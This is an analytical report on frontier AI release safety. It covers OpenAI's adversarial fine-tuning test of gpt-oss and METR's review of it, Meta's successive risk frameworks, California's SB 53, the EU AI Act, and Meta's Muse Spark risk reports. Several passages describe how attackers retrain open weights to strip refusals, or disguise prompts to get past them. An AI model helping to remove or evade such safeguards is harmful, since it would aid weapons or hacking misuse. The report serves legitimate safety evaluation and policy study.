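The comparison with the High level may instead understate the model's capabilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy, with many puzzles about codes but no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools and did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. They also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, while Tse and colleagues recommend testing the full range of ways to alter a model, including editing its weights directly and merging it with other models.

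The estimate will also become outdated. It describes what a skilled team could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but the weights will still be available when people have better training methods and data. Attackers will probably move on to stronger open models before this matters much for gpt-oss.

### What METR reviewed, and what it did not

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its published account.

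OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. The draft's preliminary results and the transcripts came from a retrained version of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models. METR was therefore advising on a plan for testing gpt-oss, and it read the gpt-oss results later in the published paper. The reviewers also had a question session with the researchers, which OpenAI says lasted an hour.

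OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. That is about the length of the July delay, but the match may be a coincidence, since METR does not date its review.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because of its importance for the High rating. In response to the reviewers, OpenAI made several changes:

- It corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, and ran all the models again.
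- It gave the biology version of gpt-oss more practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures, which made the simulated attack stronger.
- It added TroubleshootingBench and updated an outdated virology test.
- It described the imagined attacker more clearly and reported how much of the model's failure came from refusals.

By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of METR's seven recommendations for getting more capability out of the model, but only two of its six for additional tests. OpenAI did not implement METR's one suggestion for a safeguard, which METR had marked as low priority. The three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. It explained why it had rejected three that reviewers considered urgent. One of these was to drop ProtocolQA from the assessment because it measured real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI's reason for keeping it was that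 it measured something the other tests did not. ProtocolQA was also the only one of the original four tests on which o3 had stayed below the experts, so keeping it favoured a rating below High.

METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's answer about the threshold. It had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, and judged that OpenAI had only partly addressed this. OpenAI described its decision as a "holistic process" and later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. In discussing this point, METR had also planned to mention differences between the draft and the published paper, but OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the passage. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions.

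METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to judge whether the threshold was in the right place, or to consider attackers with more resources than those in OpenAI's definition. Attackers could gain such resources if, for example, a biology company retrained gpt-oss extensively for honest purposes and published the result for others to build on. METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI carried out a serious version of the test it had chosen, but it is not an independent finding that the release was safe.

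### Filtered data and trained refusals

OpenAI filtered the released models' training data for harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. As a further precaution, it cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

Neither step seems to have made much difference. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but did not have its biology data cut in this way. After they removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as they would have expected without the cut. The two models differ in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, much stricter filtering reduced small models to guessing on one test of the unwanted knowledge. OpenAI reused an old filter, which a low-effort developer could also have done, but it also measured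 the effect and published a disappointing result.

OpenAI also trained the models to refuse dangerous requests and resist common tricks for getting around refusals. They did about as well as o4-mini at both. They did worse than o4-mini when a user's instructions conflicted with those of the company running the model, which makes it harder for that company to set its own limits. The team's own retraining showed that these refusals protect only against people who use gpt-oss unmodified.

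### A test that has always ended in release

OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. Altman had already announced a planned launch week before the testing was over, and the results then allowed OpenAI to go ahead with the release it had planned. No worst-case fine-tuning test is publicly known to have stopped a release, so critics can reasonably suspect that such tests only document decisions that companies have already made.

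The record is too short to show this, though. Suppose a genuine test would stop one release in five (an invented figure). Two releases in a row would then pass 64% of the time, and ten in a row about 11% of the time. With so few published tests, we would expect an unbroken run of passes even from honest developers. Failures may also be harder to see than passes, because a company could quietly cancel an unannounced model whose test went badly.

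A developer can also avoid failing by choosing to test a model that is likely to pass. On general benchmarks, gpt-oss came close to o4-mini and fell short of o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. The company therefore had good reason to expect a pass, and the result seems to have been in real doubt only in biology. Releasing a weaker model is a sensible precaution, but it also means that the test was not a demanding one of OpenAI's willingness to withhold a model.

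OpenAI has also never said which scores would have stopped the release, or what it would have done if gpt-oss had turned out to be clearly ahead of other open models in biology. METR suggests that developers share concrete thresholds with the public or with outside reviewers before they run the tests. Outsiders could then check the result against a standard that the developer could no longer adjust.

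OpenAI's description of how much the tests mattered has also changed. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, instead says the results led them to believe that the new harm from the release would be limited. The later wording no longer connects the tests to the decision, though the change may only reflect an editor's or reviewer's preference.

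The outside reviewers mostly changed the tests and the paper. As far as the published record shows, OpenAI did not alter the model in response to the results, and safety testing affected the release only by delaying it.

### What a low-effort developer would have skipped

A developer that wanted to look careful with the least effort would have tested refusals in the released version and published the scores. Most of OpenAI's competitors reported no more than that. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten model families, each the most downloaded 2025 release from one of the ten leading organisations on Hugging Face. The documentation for six covered at least something about choosing training data for safety, but only that for gpt-oss described tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. The other nine families included Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Z.AI's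 GLM-4.5. Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have run tests without reporting them. Even so, tampering tests are far better evidence of investment in safety than a use policy, because nine of the ten developers did not visibly run them.

OpenAI also did several things that would make its position harder to defend if something went wrong, and it would have had little reason to do them if it had no interest in what its tests found. It stated that an attacker could remove the refusals and that its data filtering had shown no clear benefit. It let three outside reviewers criticise the method and published how many of their recommendations it had not adopted, with its reasons for the urgent ones. heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that OpenAI made evaluation code, prompts and guidelines public.

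Because the weights are public, other researchers can also retrain gpt-oss and see whether they can make it more capable than OpenAI did. If a university laboratory did much better on a small budget, OpenAI's estimate would look careless. But retraining at the scale OpenAI assumed is expensive, and a researcher who succeeded might not want to publish the details.

The tests probably cost OpenAI less than they would have cost most other developers, which makes them a more informative signal. OpenAI already had the training software, the biology and hacking tests, and experience removing refusals from its hosted models for internal evaluation.

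A rich company with little interest in safety could hire people to run a similar test, choose an easy threshold and announce a pass. This is easier now that OpenAI has described its approach. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is therefore better evidence of its interest in safety in 2025 than the same work would be for a company that copied the procedure today.

The tests are good evidence that OpenAI invested in finding out how dangerous gpt-oss could become, but much weaker evidence that it would have withheld the model if the results had been bad.

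### Who has repeated the method since

OpenAI seems not to have released a new open model on which it could repeat the method. In July 2026 Fortune still referred to OpenAI's open models as the pair from the previous year, and the releases OpenAI listed between late September and early November 2026 were hosted products.

Other developers have been slow to take up the idea, given how often people recommend it. In 2026 Thinking Machines did a narrower version, retraining its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests before publishing them. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits OpenAI with the framework. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open-weight release. But in their account of Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, they do not say whether anyone retrained the model to make it more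 dangerous.

The next tests will be harder to pass. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues found every model they tested well below High in hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's hosted model Astra reached Critical, the level above High, in September 2026. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, open-weight developers will have models with similar hacking ability between March and September 2027. Wallace and colleagues expected something like this, and warned that even small open models might eventually reach High. An honest worst-case test of such a model would probably give its developer a reason not to publish it, and the developer would then have to give up a release it wanted.

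## Meta's Frontier AI Framework and what makes a release promise binding

OpenAI has never disclosed which test scores would have stopped it from publishing gpt-oss. Six months before that release, Meta had published its Frontier AI Framework, dated February 3, 2025, which set rules for when it would hold a model back (Meta, 2025). Meta had agreed to write a framework in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Fifteen other companies signed at the same time, so having a framework does little to set Meta apart. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Meta belongs to, notes that the biological thresholds in published frameworks are mostly slight variations on the same idea.

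### Catastrophic outcomes and three levels of risk

Meta starts from the harms it wants to prevent, whereas some other developers define their thresholds by what a model can do. It lists six catastrophic outcomes, three involving hacking and fraud and three involving chemical and biological weapons. For each, it describes one or more threat scenarios, which are ways someone might use a model to cause that outcome. One outcome, for example, is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, a small group of such people learns enough to complete complex laboratory work. Meta then lists the abilities a model would need to help them and tests for those abilities.

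Meta's framework lists an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (people could not already bring it about with existing tools), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Meta then assigns each model to one of three levels.

| Level | Test | What Meta promised in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario | It may release the model |
| High | "Significant uplift", but not enough to carry out a scenario | No release until mitigations bring the risk down to moderate |
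| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned form of release | No further development until it finds adequate mitigations |

Meta promised to stop developing any model it rated critical, but its framework allowed it to revise that rating. Meta would pause work on the model and check whether any other barrier would still keep the scenario from leading to catastrophe. If it found one, it would add it to the framework as a new scenario and test the model again, and the rating could then drop to high. This is reasonable if the barrier is real, but it also means Meta could lower a model's rating by rewriting the framework after seeing the result.

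The wording here comes from version 1.1 of the framework. Meta's later change log has no entry for that version, so it does not show what the revision changed.

### How one model could land on any level

Suppose a developer tests a new model by asking volunteers with little scientific training to plan difficult laboratory work. In this invented example, 10% succeed with textbooks and the internet, 24% with a competitor's open-weight model, and 30% with the new model.

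The new model triples the success rate compared with the internet, but adds six percentage points compared with the competitor's model. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models, so the smaller figure seems to be the relevant one. Meta gives no number for "significant". It explains in a footnote that the science of testing is not good enough to supply one, and that senior decision-makers approve the final assessment. Under these rules, one executive could call six points significant and block the release, while another could rate the model moderate and publish it.

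The term "uniquely enable" gives Meta even more discretion. Meta's definition requires that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. If the competitor's model can also take a few volunteers through the whole scenario, the new model does not uniquely enable it, however dangerous both models are. Even without a competitor, someone could argue that the group might have hired a biologist instead. If the definition is read literally, almost no model would count as critical.

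Meta judges risk in the "proposed deployment context", so the same weights could be rated moderate as a hosted service and high as a download. Suppose trained refusals cut the success rate from 30% to 12% when the developer hosts the model, and retraining a downloaded copy brings it back to 30%. The rule should treat these cases differently, but this makes the rating depend on how seriously the developer takes retraining by other people.

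A company could also argue that the framework did not apply to its model. Meta's introduction covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but its glossary mentions only models that exceed them. On the narrower reading, a developer slightly behind its rivals would not have had to assess its model.

### The April 2026 revision

Meta replaced its first framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on April 7, 2026. The new text is much longer and more specific, and it strengthens the promise in some ways and weakens it in others.

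| Subject | Version 1.1 | April 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Also those likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier models in a risk area, or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Tighter |
| Risk areas | Hacking and fraud, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of human control over AI | Tighter |
| High level | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Softer label, similar rule |
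| Critical level | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Looser |
| Access to a critical model | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" | Looser |
| Reporting | Model cards and papers, with no fixed contents | A report on each frontier release, with a list of required contents | Tighter |
| Decision-maker | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Clearer |

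The new label for the high level changes little, because Meta could already release a high-risk model under the first framework once it had reduced the risk to moderate, and the same condition applies now. The critical level changed more. Meta used to promise a pause as soon as a model appeared to enable a scenario. In one part of the new document, it promises to continue development only if risks are "within acceptable levels", and in another only if validated safeguards reduce them to moderate or lower. A strict reader could interpret the second wording as requiring the old pause, but the first is harder to interpret that way.

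Meta also made "substantially contribute" its main test in place of "uniquely enable", and defines it as being a material factor in the outcome. A model can be a material factor even if a competitor's model is one too, so this closes the largest gap in the old critical level. (The old high level never required uniqueness, so the change matters less there.)

Meta also changed the baseline, though less visibly. In 2025 an outcome was "net new" if existing tools could not produce it. An outcome could therefore have dropped off the list once somebody released a model capable of producing it, because that model would have counted as an existing tool. The new definition excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, and the hacking scenarios likewise compare costs with a world without frontier AI. But Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the comparison group may use existing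 AI models, so the study with volunteers in the invented example could still produce either answer.

Some parts of the new text contain numbers. Meta first tries a model on simple hacking challenges, giving it ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds on 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and will not deploy it in that form until harder tests are complete. This first trigger is fairly sensitive, because a model that solved each challenge on 13% of single attempts would solve about 75% of them within ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰). In the harder tests, the model counts as high-risk if, for example, it breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

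The numbers for safeguards are less demanding. For a model above the moderate level, Meta would accept, for example, at least 80% safe responses on a set of biological weapons questions and at least 40% under typical attacks, so a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack. Meta calls the figures illustrative and reserves the right to change them.

### What the revision means for open weights

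In its first framework, Meta wrote that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". Meta dropped that sentence from the 2026 text, where it still praises openness but mentions sharing weights only where that is consistent with the framework's processes. The earlier intention was never firm, as Mark Zuckerberg had said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make a model unsafe to open-source (Fortune, 2025). Dropping the sentence gives Meta more freedom to keep models closed, for safety or for profit.

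Meta made its testing rules for open weights much stricter. It promises that when it is considering publishing a model's weights, it will train the model further in each relevant field to estimate how capable others could make it. OpenAI ran a similar worst-case fine-tuning test on gpt-oss. Meta also promises to assess safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model, and to update its published report if it releases the weights of a previously closed model.

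Together, these rules would make it very hard to publish the weights of a high-risk model. Meta would have to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate even if someone retrains the model, and nobody has yet built refusals that reliably survive retraining. Filtering the training data might help, but a filtered model would probably not have reached the high level. Meta does not state this conclusion, and could avoid it through a generous reading of "realistic" attacks, but this is still the strongest promise about open weights in either version.

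By October 2026 Meta's framework had its third name in 20 months, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. When Meta published Muse Spark Open, it announced that it had evaluated the model under this framework and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta did not explain in the announcement how those thresholds relate to the ones from April, or how close the model came to them. It did report extra safety training for the open model, which fits the April emphasis on how a model reaches its users.

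### What the independent board could block

Under the April text, the Chief AI Officer approves each deployment and also supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who runs the assessments. Meta has a company-wide risk review, and its board of directors oversees compliance, but the framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve a release.

In August 2026 Zuckerberg proposed a further check. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases meet them. The power to approve criteria is a veto, at least on paper, because the board could refuse if Meta wanted to raise a threshold so that a new model would pass. The power to review releases may be much weaker, because a review can take place after publication and the board may not be able to prevent a release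 that breaks the rules.

Meta's existing Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its advice on general policy does not. The new arrangement would instead carry authority over the policy, with an uncertain role in individual cases. For open weights, authority over individual cases matters more, because a single mistaken release can't be undone.

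Much also depends on who the members are. If Zuckerberg meant the company's directors, he could replace them, because he controls most of the shareholder votes. A separate body with its own funding and fixed terms would be harder to overrule.

Zuckerberg's own views give some reason for caution. *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that accompanied the proposal, treats balance of power as the foundation of safety and calls for superintelligence to be distributed widely. According to Axios, he wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk. He was writing about government policy, but a board that delayed a Meta model would also slow an American release. The proposal would be good evidence of safety investment if Meta gave the board the power to stop a release before publication, since a company that wanted only the appearance of oversight would have good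 reason to withhold that power.

### Why a distant threshold costs almost nothing

Meta said in 2025 that the outcomes listed in its framework did not reflect what its models could do at the time, so it was promising to withhold models it did not yet have.

Some notation helps to show what such a promise costs a developer that has no interest in safety:

- q is the chance that one of its models reaches the threshold while the promise is in force.
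- L is what it would lose by withholding that model.
- P is the price of breaking the promise, in fines and reputation.
- A is the price of amending the promise first.

When the time comes, this developer will choose the cheapest way out. The expected cost of making the promise is therefore about

q × min(L, P, A)

Suppose q is 10%, withholding the model would lose the developer $500 million, breaking the promise would cost $50 million, and amending it would cost $10 million in bad press. The developer would amend the promise, so the expected cost of making it is about $1 million. If the developer could not amend the promise, it would break it, and the expected cost would be $5 million. If it could do neither, it would have to withhold the model, and the expected cost would be $50 million. A reputation for care could easily be worth more than $1 million, so a careless developer makes the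 promise too. The promise costs a careful developer nothing extra, because it would have withheld the model anyway.

For the same reason, heavier penalties may achieve little. Raising P from $50 million to $5 billion changes nothing in the example, because the developer would change its promise rather than break it.

Meta can amend its framework at any time. It promises to publish each update with reasons and have two of its own executives confirm it, which takes little effort. The April revision changed even the promise to stop development. Meta recorded that change plainly in its log, with "Stop" printed beside "Develop with Mitigations", so it probably wasn't trying to hide a retreat. The revision also tightened several other parts of the framework, so as a whole it isn't good evidence of carelessness.

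But the chance of reaching a threshold, q, is rising. It will no longer be small if open-weight models reach the hacking ability of today's best closed models during 2027. What Meta does with its thresholds then will be far more informative than its decision to adopt them in 2025.

### What a public promise can still do

Defenders of these frameworks can reply that amending one exposes a company to scrutiny. Once a threshold is public, journalists and researchers can compare versions and ask why the company changed it just before a launch. A company with no published threshold never has to answer that question. This is a fair point, but the scrutiny depends on somebody noticing the change. A change in the comparison group of an uplift study is harder to report than a change from "stop" to "develop", but it could matter just as much.

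A written rule also helps employees who want to object, because they can point to a missing test or an unexplained rating instead of only saying that a model seems dangerous. In April Meta promised employees a channel for reporting breaches of the framework, anonymously if they prefer, and protection from retaliation. However, all reports eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who are responsible for the decisions that employees are most likely to complain about.

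The most persuasive reply is that a company can't tell whether its model has reached a threshold without people and tests to find out, and it has to pay for these while the threshold is still far away. Meta's April text requires work on every frontier release, whatever the result. Each report must cover the methods, the time and resources spent, the access given to outside evaluators, results for comparable models, and known problems that could make the tests misleading. Meta also promises to hide some tests from the teams that train its models, so that the teams can't train the models to pass them.

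Some of the triggers for further testing were also within reach when Meta wrote them. One applies when a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional familiar with them two hours or more, which leading models can now do. Meta must then run harder tests, such as whether the model can do the research of a senior engineer. These duties are better evidence of investment in safety than the thresholds are, because a developer with no testing team would find them a burden from the first release. They are evidence only if Meta carries them out, but that is easier to check than a promise about a future model.

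### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives a framework like Meta's some legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

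The law leaves the contents of the promise mostly to the developer. A framework must explain how the company sets and applies thresholds, but the legislature did not set any. A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. In the notation above, SB 53 raises P but barely changes A.

The law does not raise P by much, either. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and Meta took in that amount roughly every three minutes in 2025, when its revenue was about $200 billion. The larger deterrent is probably a public lawsuit, with internal documents as evidence. The law's future is also uncertain, since President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

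SB 53 also affects how much credit Meta deserves for its April revision. Several of the improvements closely match the law's requirements, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the published reasons for amendments, the reports to authorities on risks from models used inside the company, and the channel for employees. Meta would have needed most of these even if it had no interest in safety. The retraining tests for open weights are better evidence of such an interest, because SB 53 does not specifically require them.

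### The EU AI Act

The central duties in the European Union's AI Act do not depend on what a company has promised, so Meta cannot change them by publishing a new framework. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the Act's exemption for open models doesn't cover frontier models. The Act's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. By the usual estimate, a model with 42 billion active parameters, the same number as Muse Spark Open, would cross the European threshold after about 40 trillion tokens of training text and the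 Californian one after about 400 trillion. Inkling falls between the two thresholds. Later reinforcement learning adds to the total, but an efficient open model could well create duties for its developer in Europe and none under SB 53.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% would be about $6 billion. The Commission can also demand information, test models itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Withdrawal is a serious threat to a hosted service but would do much less about weights people have already downloaded, so the fine is the more useful penalty for open models.

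The Act doesn't state how much risk is too much. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign it commit to writing a safety framework, defining levels of acceptable risk and reporting to the EU's AI Office. They can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

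The refusal did not free Meta from the Act, and it may have been a sincere objection to vague rules. But xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and Meta could have done the same if its main objection had been to the chapters on copyright or transparency. It instead declined an additional safety commitment that several competitors accepted, which is modest evidence that it valued its freedom to change course. Its conduct since then is less clear-cut, because the April framework's rule for when to review the text closely follows the code, including the test of whether the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence has been "materially undermined".

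### Which promises the laws make binding

| Promise | Under SB 53 | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| To publish a framework and follow it | Binding, in its current wording | Expected of companies that sign the code |
| To test frontier models before release | Binding as far as the framework promises it | Binding for models with systemic risk |
| To reduce severe risks | Binding as far as the framework promises it | Binding, but with no fixed level |
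| To withhold weights above a threshold | Binding until the developer changes the threshold | No fixed threshold, though the Commission can restrict a model |
| To leave the threshold where it is | Not binding | Not binding |

Meta's commitments therefore bind it most firmly on procedure. It would risk a penalty if it skipped a test that its framework requires, or if it rated a model's risk high and then published the model without reducing that risk. But a penalty is much less likely if Meta rates a borderline model moderate, because the phrase "substantially contribute" leaves so much to judgment. SB 53 also excuses some mistaken statements if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

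The independent board could close part of the gap that SB 53 leaves. If Meta wrote into its framework that no threshold may change without the board's consent, ignoring the board would breach the framework, and the state could sue. Amending a promise would then require persuading outsiders instead of two executives. This would raise A, the difficulty of amending a promise, which neither law increases much. Meta could still try to remove the consent clause, so the board would also need a veto over its removal.

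## Muse Spark: withheld in April 2026, opened in October

Meta published its revised framework on April 7, 2026, and launched Muse Spark the next day. Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division run by Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang. People could use it in Meta's assistant, Meta AI, but could not download its weights as they could with Llama. Over the next six months, Wang gave safety as the reason for withholding the weights, and Meta published a long report on how dangerous the model was. In October, Meta published the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark Open.

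### From a closed launch to open weights

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 8 | Meta launched Muse Spark and kept the weights private |
| April 28 | Meta dated its safety report on the model |
| May | Wang said safety checks had made Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing" |
| July 9 | Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API, an interface for using a hosted model in other software |
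| August 10 | Meta published the weights of the much smaller Muse Glimmer and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2 |
| September 2 | Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, with no decision on its weights |
| October 12 | Meta introduced Muse Wonder and kept it closed |
| October 15 | Meta published the weights of version 1.2 as Muse Spark Open |

Meta never presented the Muse family as permanently closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that on launch day Zuckerberg promised new open-source Muse models. But Constantin reported that in September Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3.

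The open release came 190 days after the closed launch and involved a different model. Wang's statement concerned the original Muse Spark. Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with extra safety training, and it shares a base model with version 1.3, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta engineers. A base model is what the first and longest stage of training produces, before the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

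### Why Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk

Under the April framework, a model is high-risk if it could substantially contribute to one of Meta's threat scenarios. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that Muse Spark was probably high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were applied, and that the risk was moderate or lower with safeguards in place. Meta could not rule out that the model could help someone carry out an attack, but it did not claim to have shown this.

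Meta first tested general laboratory knowledge, which is as useful for medicine as for weapons. The table compares Muse Spark with two open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick.

| Test | Muse Spark | Kimi K2.5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in molecular biology | 54.4% | 45.1% | 41.2% |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 49.7% | 41.6% | 26.1% |
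| Practical knowledge of human pathogens | 55.7% | 53.8% | 44.9% |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures (attempted questions only) | 87.3% | 79.5% | 64.7% |

Muse Spark scored well above the expert baseline on the troubleshooting and pathogen tests, and about as well as the leading closed models. It was far ahead of Llama 4 Maverick, so publishing it would have been a large advance over Meta's earlier open models. It would have been a smaller advance over what was already public, because anyone could download Kimi K2.5.

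Someone who knows virology may still be unable to make a weapon, so Meta worked with the consultancy Faculty on 44 further tasks, based on the points at which an attacker without help would be likely to fail. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called a model "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers earned at least half of the available points on average, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%. It also gave the tasks to three open-weight models, which it did not name. The table shows how many tasks each model completed at the "possibly enabling" level or higher.

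| Tasks | Muse Spark | Best open model | Second open model | Third open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Planning and logistics | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

(Meta's text puts the biological score at 53%, but its own count of 8 out of 16 makes it 50%. The third open model refused some tasks, which Meta left out.)

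These scores could be too low or too high. The models had no internet access or other tools, so Meta treats the results as a lower bound. But Meta left out "critical failures", single mistakes that would ruin an attempt, because its experts could not agree on how to define them. An answer with one fatal error could still count as enabling. The best open model graded all the answers, including its own, which may have raised its score slightly. A separate group of specialists read some of Muse Spark's answers for Meta and agreed that without safeguards the model could lower the barriers for an attacker.

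Meta rated the other two risk areas moderate. In hacking, Muse Spark solved 70% of isolated challenges but completed none of ten attacks that required breaking into several connected machines. Meta also judged that the model lacked the abilities and tendencies that would lead to a loss of human control.

### Which safeguards existed only in the hosted service

Meta credited Muse Spark's refusals to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails in the hosted service. A freshly downloaded copy would lack only the guardrails, which included Meta's instructions to the model, measures against people who kept trying to misuse it, and long-term monitoring of users' behaviour. Meta did not describe all the guardrails, saying that details would help attackers.

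The filtering cannot have been enough by itself, because Meta still rated the model high-risk. Most of the reassuring results concern refusals. Meta AI refused 98.0% of the questions in BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, while Kimi K2.5 refused 21.2% and DeepSeek R1 13.3%. Meta AI also refused 99.4% of questions about chemical weapons. When testers disguised the BioTIER questions with any of five common tricks, it still refused more than 92%. Both results are far above the example minimums in Meta's framework.

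But Meta measured these refusal rates on the hosted service, so they do not measure how often the model would have refused without the guardrails. The hacking results give a rough idea. Attackers got harmful answers in 9.0% of attempts against the model alone and 8.2% against Meta AI, which suggests that most of the resistance was in the weights. The guardrails had a bigger effect on harmless questions about computer security, of which the model alone refused 11.0% and the service refused 17.6% or 30.3%, depending on the mode. If the guardrails made as little difference to dangerous requests in biology as they did to the hacking attempts, a downloaded copy would have refused nearly as many of those requests as Meta AI did, until someone trained the refusals away.

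Meta did not test what would happen if someone did that. It explained that it had assumed attackers would not have the weights, which was reasonable for a closed model. It also put off a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help highly skilled groups develop new biological agents, because it considered this less relevant to a chat assistant without an API. Meta promised further reports if it released the model in a substantially different way.

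### How well the report supports Wang's statement

The April findings are a good reason not to publish the original Muse Spark. For tests on which the released model refused too often, Meta used a "helpful-only" version without safety training. That version still refused some requests, and Meta overcame those refusals by changing the model's instructions, which anyone with a downloaded copy can also do. The results therefore approximate what an attacker could do with the model after removing its refusals. Meta's testing covered about half of what OpenAI did in its worst-case test of gpt-oss, where OpenAI also trained the model to be better at biology. Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk even without that extra training.

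Wang's statement is also consistent with a report that Meta dated earlier, so he did not invent the danger in response to complaints about the closed launch. But it isn't independent evidence, because Wang is one of the two executives who decide Meta's risk ratings and he runs the division that benefits from a closed model. Meta had already chosen a closed launch by April 8, and the report explains why the hosted service was safe enough to release but does not describe a decision about publishing the weights.

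Meta deserves some credit for the high rating. A careless developer could have pointed to the unnamed open model, which did about as well, and rated its own moderate. By choosing high, Meta committed itself to building safeguards and made a later open release harder to defend. OpenAI did not face that problem with gpt-oss, because it found that the model was below its High level before counting any safeguards. Still, a high rating was easier for Meta to accept in 2026 than it would have been a few years earlier. OpenAI had treated a hosted product as High in biology since July 2025 and kept selling it. For a closed model, a high rating mostly means extra work on refusals and monitoring, and it also suggests that the model is among the best.

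### More capable by July

The reports Meta published between withholding Muse Spark in April and promising to open version 1.2 are not reassuring about the underlying model, which is some evidence that safety findings were not what kept it closed. In the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta kept the same risk levels for a version that reasons for longer and uses several copies of the model at once. In the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9, Meta again rated the model high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and said it could no longer rule out a high risk in hacking.

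| Test | Original Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens | 55.7% | 61.9% |
| Cybench hacking challenges, one attempt each | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| CyberGym, on flaws in real software | 43.5% | 59.0% |
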